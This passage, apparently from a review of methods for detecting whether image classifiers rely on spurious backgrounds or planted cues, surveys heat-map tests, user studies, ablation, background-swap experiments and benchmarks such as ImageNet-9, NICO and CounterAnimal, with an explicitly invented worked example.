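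The assumed right answer is also questionable. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same dataset and found that it could be accurate with the animals alone, the backgrounds alone, or both. A map that marks the dog may therefore be partly right. They raise a similar objection to some of Yang and Kim's tests, in which a pasted dog appears in only some kinds of scene, so a network could ignore the dog and rely on the scene. In one of these tests, however, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent, so that network did rely on the dog in at least some pictures.

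### Forcing the classifier to use the cue

Zhou and colleagues designed a test to avoid this ambiguity. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict them. They then added a cue to every picture with the positive label. The cue was a watermark, a blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue in part of the picture. A network could exceed 50 per cent accuracy only by chance or by using the cue. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95 per cent.

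Almost all the relevance should then fall in the area where the cue can appear, but none of the five heat-map methods achieved this consistently. SHAP, the best of them, placed on average 69 per cent of the relevance in that area, which covered 40 per cent of the picture. The resulting outside-inside ratio of 0.30 looks like a clear focus on the cue, but 31 per cent of the relevance lay on pixels that carried no information about the label. With natural labels, an author might have mistaken that 31 per cent for evidence from the bird.

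The maps were often worse at revealing the absence of a watermark than its presence. A classifier can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the other label, but a heat map has nothing visible to mark. The same could happen with dogs and cats if only the cats had collars, since a missing collar would be evidence for "dog". The maps were also no better at finding faint cues than conspicuous ones, and people need the most help finding faint cues. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a heat-map method before using it on a real classifier. The developer first trains a network that must use a known cue, then checks that the method marks it.

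Different methods can also lead to different conclusions about the same kind of cue. In an example from *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as a blank image turns into the picture, marks both the object and the background. A smoothed and squared variant marks the blue sky. Someone who saw only the first map might accept the classifier. The paper also reports a test on a network trained with a planted background, following the 2020 design by Adebayo and colleagues, and describes the variant as the most promising method for finding the problem.

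### When the user doesn't know the cue

In most of these tests, the researchers know where to look. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what the cue might be. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the pictures of one class. They then added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. If the network reassigned more than 85 per cent of these to the cue's class, they classified it as relying on the cue. They classified a network as normal if it reassigned fewer than 10 per cent for every combination of cue and class they tried.

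The next table gives the SSIM between heat maps of pictures with the tag and an ideal map that marks only the tag. A useful method should score high for a network that relies on the tag and low for one that doesn't.

| Heat map | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, normal network | Dog breeds, network relies on tag | Dog breeds, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
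| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dog breeds, the maps' similarity to the ideal map was nearly the same in both cases, and the plain gradient was closer to the ideal map for the normal network. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it, and the same is true of a bright dog. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

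A user who doesn't know about the tag may never look at a picture that contains it, so the researchers also compared the two networks' maps for pictures without the tag. For hands, the SSIM was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 with the other methods. They conclude that the maps would not alert a user. But they describe values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the maps differed. A user, however, sees only one network's maps and has no normal network to compare them with.

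When the researchers tested for each cue by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results did not reveal the planted cue. Influence functions, which rank the training pictures by their effect on a prediction, pointed to training pictures with the tag only when the test picture had one too.

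### What users concluded

Both studies by Adebayo and colleagues also asked people to judge classifiers of dog breeds. In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a classifier for sale. The classifier that relied on backgrounds received median ratings of 2 with the gradient and SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal classifier. Most participants noticed that the maps for the classifier that relied on backgrounds did not highlight the part they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong.

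The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings on the same scale.

| Explanation shown | Normal classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told | Faulty classifier, not told | Faulty classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
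| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who saw TCAV results and knew about possible cues rejected the faulty classifier. The researchers therefore call the methods ineffective when the cue is unknown, but their table supports a milder conclusion. Among participants who didn't know about possible cues, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3 but left the normal one at 4. These explanations seem to have raised some doubt about the faulty classifier specifically, though 3 is still too high for a classifier that nobody should use. Influence functions lowered both ratings, which suggests they made participants more suspicious of classifiers in general.

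These participants knew their task was to find faults. An author who wants to show that a new training method finds object features has less reason to look for faults.

### A reply and some newer methods

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, defend the explanations but not people's ability to read them. They used simple computer-generated shapes to train 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that didn't. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation alone which kind of network had produced it. They tested the classifier on networks it hadn't seen, where guessing would be right half the time.

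Given heat maps, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time on one dataset and 99 to 100 per cent on the other. It did better than chance even for pictures that didn't contain the cue and came from classes unrelated to it. Many of these maps show nothing that a person could recognise as a sign of the cue. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about spurious cues, but in a form that people can't see.

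They also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In one test with artificial explanations, an ideal heat map marking a known cue scored 1.000, and pure noise scored 0.965. This objection applies most clearly to their own simple pictures. Adebayo and colleagues report a structural similarity (SSIM) below 0.005 between unrelated natural images, so their scores for X-rays and dogs are probably more informative.

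The reply doesn't show that visual inspection works. The classifier learned from thousands of explanations, all for the same cue and labeled with the right answer, whereas a person inspecting a published figure has only a few unlabeled maps. The reply does suggest that explanations can be useful without anyone looking at them, at least for cues that a researcher can think of and plant.

An explanation can also link a prediction to particular regions of particular training pictures, as in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025). Bacha and George report that this revealed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional methods missed. For the mole with ink beside it, such an explanation might point to the ink in several training pictures of different moles, which would be easier to interpret than a bright area around one mole.

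Counterfactual explanations show an altered version of the picture that receives a different label. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses them to correct a classifier during training, while a teacher gives feedback on the alterations. The paper reports that this method outperformed alternatives on five datasets without prior knowledge of the misleading cues. The teacher must still recognise the cue in the altered picture, which may be hard when the cue is a slight blur.

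According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), such alterations must not be too small, or they can resemble random noise and a person can learn nothing from them. Each picture should also have several different alterations, because a single one may reveal only one of the features that the classifier uses. For a picture of a dog, one alteration might change the label by changing only the ears, and another by changing only the lawn.

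## Testing the features by changing the object, the background and the setting

Researchers can test whether a classifier depends on context by measuring the effect of switching off a feature inside it, erasing or corrupting part of the picture, pasting the object onto another background, or using photographs from settings absent in training. The tests later in this list are closer to the conditions in which people will use the classifier, but they also change more things at once, so it is harder to tell which change mattered.

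### Switching off a feature

The easiest test, feature ablation, needs no new pictures. The researcher replaces a feature's value with a fixed one, such as zero, and recomputes the score. In the invented dog classifier, the picture on grass had a score of 0.30. Switching off the nose word, which has the highest weight, lowers the score to 0.20, so the answer is still "dog". Switching off the grass word lowers it to −0.30, and the answer changes.

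When the score is a weighted sum of features, ablating a feature on one picture adds nothing, because the score changes by exactly the feature's contribution. Ablating it over many pictures shows how many labels depend on it. Ablation is also informative in the earlier layers of a deep network, where a feature's effect depends on everything computed after it.

The result can depend on the value that replaces a feature. Zero makes sense for a visual word such as grass, which many pictures don't contain, but a learned feature may never be zero in a real picture. A common alternative is the feature's average. If grass makes up a fifth of the patches in an average picture, the grass word still contributes 0.40, so the score is 0.10 and the answer remains "dog".

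Ablation tests whether a feature affects the output, but it doesn't show what in the image gave the feature its value. If a "fur" feature also responds to dry grass, switching it off removes both effects. Ablation can also miss a context that several features share.

### Erasing part of the picture

A researcher can test which part of a picture matters by erasing the object or its surroundings and recording how the feature and the score change. Lopez-Paz and colleagues did this by blacking out boxes in the image. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masks smaller regions, made up of related pixels, and measures the effect on CLIP. These tests show whether the erased pixels affect the output, but they require a mask or a box, and the result depends on what replaces those pixels.

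Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, made several altered versions of the same photographs. Their ImageNet-9 collection sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, with 5,045 training and 450 test pictures per class. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that three ResNet-50 networks labelled correctly. Two networks learned from ordinary pictures, one from about four times as many as the other. The third learned from pictures of objects on random backgrounds. Random guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time.

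| Test pictures | Ordinary training, larger set | Ordinary training | Random-background training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 86.0 | 73.2 |
| Object on black | 84.1 | 63.2 | 74.9 |
| Object's shape blacked out | 55.8 | 42.2 | 26.7 |
| Object's box blacked out | 34.0 | 32.9 | 15.3 |
| Object's box filled with background | 43.6 | 40.5 | 14.6 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
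| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6 | 53.6 | 71.5 |
| Object on a background from one particular other class | 71.2 | 48.8 | 71.1 |

The networks with ordinary training did far better than chance when the object was erased, so they use information in the background. But the result depends on how the object is erased. The first network scored 55.8 per cent when only the object's shape was blacked out and 34.0 per cent when the whole box around it was. A blacked-out dog still has the outline of a dog, but this may not explain all of the 22-point difference, because the box also hides the background next to the animal.

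Even a box covering the object carries some information about the class, because the box's size is related to it. Xiao and colleagues trained another network only on objects against black, with no backgrounds, and it still labelled about 23 per cent of the background-only pictures correctly.

The same network correctly classified 84.2 per cent of new objects on black backgrounds but only 54.6 per cent of ordinary photographs. It can't have learned to rely on natural backgrounds, since its training pictures had none. So if accuracy falls sharply when a researcher changes or blacks out the background, the reason may be only that the new pictures are unlike the training pictures.

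### Corrupting the object or the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, used random noise, as in the test with Salient ImageNet, but added it either to the whole object or to everything else. They used RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes with a mask for every object. They compared the accuracies with a measure called relative foreground sensitivity:

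RFS = (a_bg − a_obj) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_obj is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is their average. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average, so RFS lies between −1 and 1. A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. With accuracies of 80 and 60 per cent, RFS is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. With 95 and 85 per cent, the gap is smaller but RFS rises to 0.5, because the largest possible gap at an average accuracy of 90 per cent is only 0.2.

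All the networks were over 90 per cent accurate on clean pictures, but their RFS differed widely. It was lowest for adversarially trained ResNets, so lists of features from such networks may overstate how much ordinary networks use context. CLIP and SimCLR, which both learn without class labels, also had lower RFS than comparable networks with ordinary training. The results also depended on the class, and for ships, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the ship.

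Moayeri and colleagues also measured how much Grad-CAM heat maps overlapped with the objects. The average overlap was similar across networks whose RFS differed greatly, so a researcher who compared two of these networks by heat maps alone could have missed a large difference in their sensitivity to the background.

A noise test usually adds more noise in total to the background than to the object because the background covers more pixels, although the researchers got similar results when they equalised the amount. Noise on the lawn around a dog can also create false evidence for another class or disturb features centred on the dog. In the corruption test by Singla and colleagues, noise on a background region lowered accuracy for loggerhead turtles by 73.8 points in ResNet-50 and 53.8 points in CLIP. These losses show that the networks are sensitive to changes in that region, but they may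 not have used the water there as evidence for a turtle.

### Pasting the object onto another background

A background swap keeps the object's pixels and changes the rest. If people still label the picture "dog" but the classifier doesn't, the old background affected the classifier's output even though it isn't part of what makes the label correct. Swaps require accurate masks and a supply of backgrounds without objects. Cutting out the object also leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old scene.

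To control for these flaws, Xiao and colleagues compared accuracy on two sets of edited pictures. Each object has a background from another picture of its own class in one set, and from a picture of a random class in the other. They call the difference in accuracy the background gap.

A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet labelled 96.2 per cent of the unaltered pictures correctly, 82.3 per cent of those with a background from the same class, and 76.3 per cent of those with a random one. Without the same-class pictures as a control, the background would seem to account for the full loss of 19.9 points. The background gap, which is the difference between the same-class and random results, is only 6.0 points. The other 13.9 points reflect the editing and any match between an object and its own scene, such as a fishing boat and a particular harbour.

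The gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for those trained only on the nine classes. The researchers could not fully explain the difference. Neither finer classes nor more pictures of the nine classes reduced the gap much.

They also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. One insect background did this for about half of the non-insect objects. The 87.5 per cent figure is a worst case and doesn't estimate how often ordinary scenes would mislead the network.

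Very large training sets don't remove the effect. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, but *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that on the Waterbirds dataset the model recognised 88.3 per cent of waterbirds shown on water and only 70.1 per cent of those shown on land. It recognised 99.1 per cent of landbirds shown on land and 90.5 per cent of those shown on water.

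All of these figures describe whole classifiers, so an author who makes a claim about one feature should also record that feature's value on each background. To connect the feature to the errors, the researcher can then keep the new background but set the feature back to its value in the original picture. In the invented classifier, restoring the grass word's value after a swap from grass to snow raises the score from −0.30 to 0.30. Restoring the nose or fur word's value has no effect, because the swap didn't change either one.

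### Unedited photographs from other settings

Photographs from new settings have no black patches or pasted edges, and they can be used to test whether the classifier predicts the label equally well in different settings. But people have to find and label them, and more than the background may differ between them.

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, tested classifiers on pictures of objects without the things that usually appear with them. In their COCO-Stuff training data, skis appear with a person in 2,209 pictures and without one in only 29. To measure how much recognizing skis depends on a person being present, they divided the classifier's average predicted probability of "ski" in ski pictures with a person by its average in ski pictures without one.

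For the 20 most dependent categories, mean average precision was 0.662 with the usual companion and 0.245 without it. The missing companion probably explains only part of this difference. Skateboards photographed alone appear from more varied angles than skateboards with riders. Average precision also tends to be lower when fewer test pictures show the object, and skis without skiers are rare.

One remedy Singh and colleagues tried reserves half of the network's features for learning from pictures without the companion. This raised the score without the companion to 0.288 and left the score with it almost unchanged. They also tested the remedy on animal attributes. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021) repeated that experiment and again found much lower scores without the companion for nearly all the attributes, but it did not reproduce some of the largest improvements. For long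 legs on animals that are not domestic, the score rose from 0.185 to 0.291 in the original paper but fell from 0.120 to 0.094 in the repetition.

*Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification* (He, Shen and Cui, 2019) describes NICO, a larger collection with labelled contexts that two of the CRLR researchers helped to build. It has about 25,000 photographs in 19 classes and was later used to test StableNet. A researcher can vary the proportions of the contexts between training and test or leave some out of training. In the hardest arrangement, a context such as snow appears only behind other animals in training and then behind dogs in the test.

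They trained a small network from scratch on the nine vehicle classes. When they split the collection at random, it classified 63.0 per cent of the test pictures correctly. When they trained it on seven contexts and tested it on three unseen ones, accuracy fell to 37.1 per cent, and to 33.7 per cent if one training context was five times as common as the others. They also adapted CRLR's balancing to networks by weighting the pictures within each small batch. This raised accuracy on the unseen contexts to 39.0 and 35.0 per cent respectively, only a small part of the loss.

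Much of that loss may have little to do with backgrounds, because NICO's contexts include "double decker" for buses and "yacht" for boats. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found that few of the animal contexts were distinct environments, so it split the pictures by colour instead.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of backgrounds in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website for recording wildlife, and labelled the background of each. They then ran one version of CLIP on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 per cent between backgrounds. For each animal, they classed photographs with the highest-accuracy background as easy and those with the lowest-accuracy background as hard. Their collection, CounterAnimal, covers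 45 animals. In a typical case, CLIP's accuracy for polar bears was 97.6 per cent on snow and 70.9 per cent on grass.

| Network | Training data | Easy pictures | Hard pictures | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the pictures) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
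| CLIP ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B, a filtered collection | 88.6 | 79.1 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

The first drop overstates the effect of the background, because the researchers chose the pictures based on where that network failed. The drops for the other networks are better evidence. Larger CLIP networks and those trained on filtered data had smaller drops, but more training data alone did not reliably reduce the drop.

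Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. But CLIP did better than most ImageNet networks on Spurious ImageNet, whose pictures were chosen because ImageNet networks failed on them. Which kind of network seems more robust therefore depends partly on which kind the researchers used to choose the pictures.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work casts doubt on whether the backgrounds cause the drops on CounterAnimal. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolates the object with a mask before CLIP classifies it. This hardly changed the drops of about 10 and 6 per cent for two of the CLIP networks, so the background can't be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* attributes the drops mainly to unusual viewpoints, changes in the animal's size, and confusion between similar species. For example, a polar bear on grass may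 be further from the camera than one on snow.

*From What to How* (2025) finds CLIP more robust to misleading visual cues than linear classifiers, and larger versions more robust than smaller ones. CLIP did much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane", and with writing in the picture. The tests may again favour CLIP, because they included cues that Neuhaus and colleagues found in an ImageNet network.

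The newest background swaps show that the problem persists in many kinds of network. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 1,137 backgrounds and varied how closely the two were related. They measured this using the lists of weights in the final layer of ten classifiers. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the lists for two classes, their distance is

D = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

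and the researchers averaged the distances over the ten classifiers after putting them on the same scale. Two kinds of duck are close together, while a duck and a television are far apart.

Accuracy fell as the distance grew in all 35 networks tested, including CLIP, dropping by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant backgrounds. The decline remained after controlling for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for visible edges around it. On some backgrounds, mostly scenes with people or human surroundings, accuracy rose with distance instead. Distances based on word meanings produced different curves, so the result concerns similarity as classifiers represent it.

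Bersch and colleagues also examined a vision transformer's errors. In some, many patches indicated the correct object, but the final answer was wrong. The correct class was among the network's top five answers in 98.7 per cent of these cases. A drawing of those patches could show that the network had found the object without explaining the error. A rule that switched to the second answer when its patches formed a compact cluster raised accuracy by 5.7 points, though the researchers tuned it on the same pictures.

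There is less evidence about multimodal models that answer in words. In the CounterAnimal tests, which offered 20 possible labels, accuracy fell from 48.0 to 39.7 per cent for MiniGPT-4 and from 40.1 to 30.1 per cent for LLaVA-1.5. These drops are small compared with CLIP's, but LLaVA still lost a quarter of its correct answers. Both systems date from 2023, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. The more recent SpurLens results suggest a similar effect in GPT-4o-mini, but that model has also had several successors.

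### When using context is reasonable

Context can help a classifier recognise an object, as water does with distant boats, and people also use the background when an object is blurred or partly hidden. Xiao and colleagues estimate that their network needed the background to label about 35 per cent of the pictures correctly, while the background caused errors in only about 3 per cent. The first figure is probably too high, because they tested the object on a random background, which removes useful context but can also cause errors itself.

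Discarding context can also hurt performance. When Singh and colleagues removed the training pictures that showed objects with their usual companions, the score on pictures without those companions rose from 0.245 to 0.284, but the score on pictures with them fell from 0.662 to 0.287. Part of this drop comes from having far fewer training pictures. In the ImageNet-9 table, training on pictures with random backgrounds lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 86.0 to 73.2 per cent.

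Whether that cost is worthwhile depends on how often backgrounds will mislead the classifier in use. With a misleading background, ordinary training gave 48.8 per cent and random-background training 71.1 per cent. If a share q of the pictures has a misleading background, the two networks do equally well when

86.0(1 − q) + 48.8q = 73.2(1 − q) + 71.1q

which gives a q of about 0.36. Ordinary training is better below that share and worse above it. But this compares unaltered pictures with pasted ones, and only the second network had seen pasted pictures in training. If every picture is a pasted one, the scores with a background from the same class are 73.8 and 71.3 per cent, and q falls to 0.10. The best choice for real photographs is therefore uncertain over a wide range.

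Whether a cue remains useful in new pictures also depends on why it appears with the object. Most boats will be on water wherever they are photographed, so water is likely to remain useful, but a copyright tag on horse pictures will stop being useful as soon as the pictures come from another website. Averages over many classes can hide such differences. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted unedited pictures by the strength of a spurious cue and compared the accuracy of 89 networks at the two ends of the ranking. The accuracy gap varied greatly between classes, and the same classes tended to have large gaps in different networks. The paper therefore recommends checking the specific classes a system will have to recognise.

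The consequences of an error also matter. A classifier that misses a few dogs in snow may still be useful for organizing a photo album, but it would be a poor choice for stopping a ski lift when a dog runs onto the track, even if such pictures were a tiny fraction of the images it processed.

### A feature that passes the visual check and fails a swap

Suppose a classifier is trained on pictures of dogs on lawns. An author finds that its highest-weighted feature for "dog" lies on the animal and names the feature "fur". The author then tests the feature on 100 new pictures of dogs on lawns and scales its values to average 1.00. The figures in the table are invented.

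The lawn-to-lawn swap controls for the effect of editing the image. Accuracy is 25 points lower on snow than on another lawn, and restoring the original value of the "fur" feature recovers 18 of those points, so this feature accounts for most of the loss. The classifier may still be adequate for photographs from the same parks, but the results don't support claims that "fur" is an object feature or that the classifier will work equally well in snow.

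| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Visual check | Strongest patch on the dog in 92 of 100 pictures | Passes, but weaker responses may lie elsewhere |
| Switch the feature off | Accuracy falls from 90 to 74 per cent | Causal for the output |
| Erase the dog and fill the gap with lawn | Feature's average falls from 1.00 to 0.55 | Depends partly on the dog |
| Paste the dog onto another lawn | Feature 0.96, accuracy 87 per cent | Editing has little effect |
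| Paste the dog onto snow | Feature 0.50, accuracy 62 per cent | Fails, because the feature also depends on the lawn |
| Keep the snow but restore the feature's original value | Accuracy rises from 62 to 80 per cent | The feature accounts for most of the loss |
| Ask people to label the snow pictures | 99 of 100 still labelled "dog" | The lawn is not part of what makes the label correct |
| Use unedited photographs of dogs in snow | Feature 0.54, accuracy 66 per cent | No evidence of equally good prediction in every setting |
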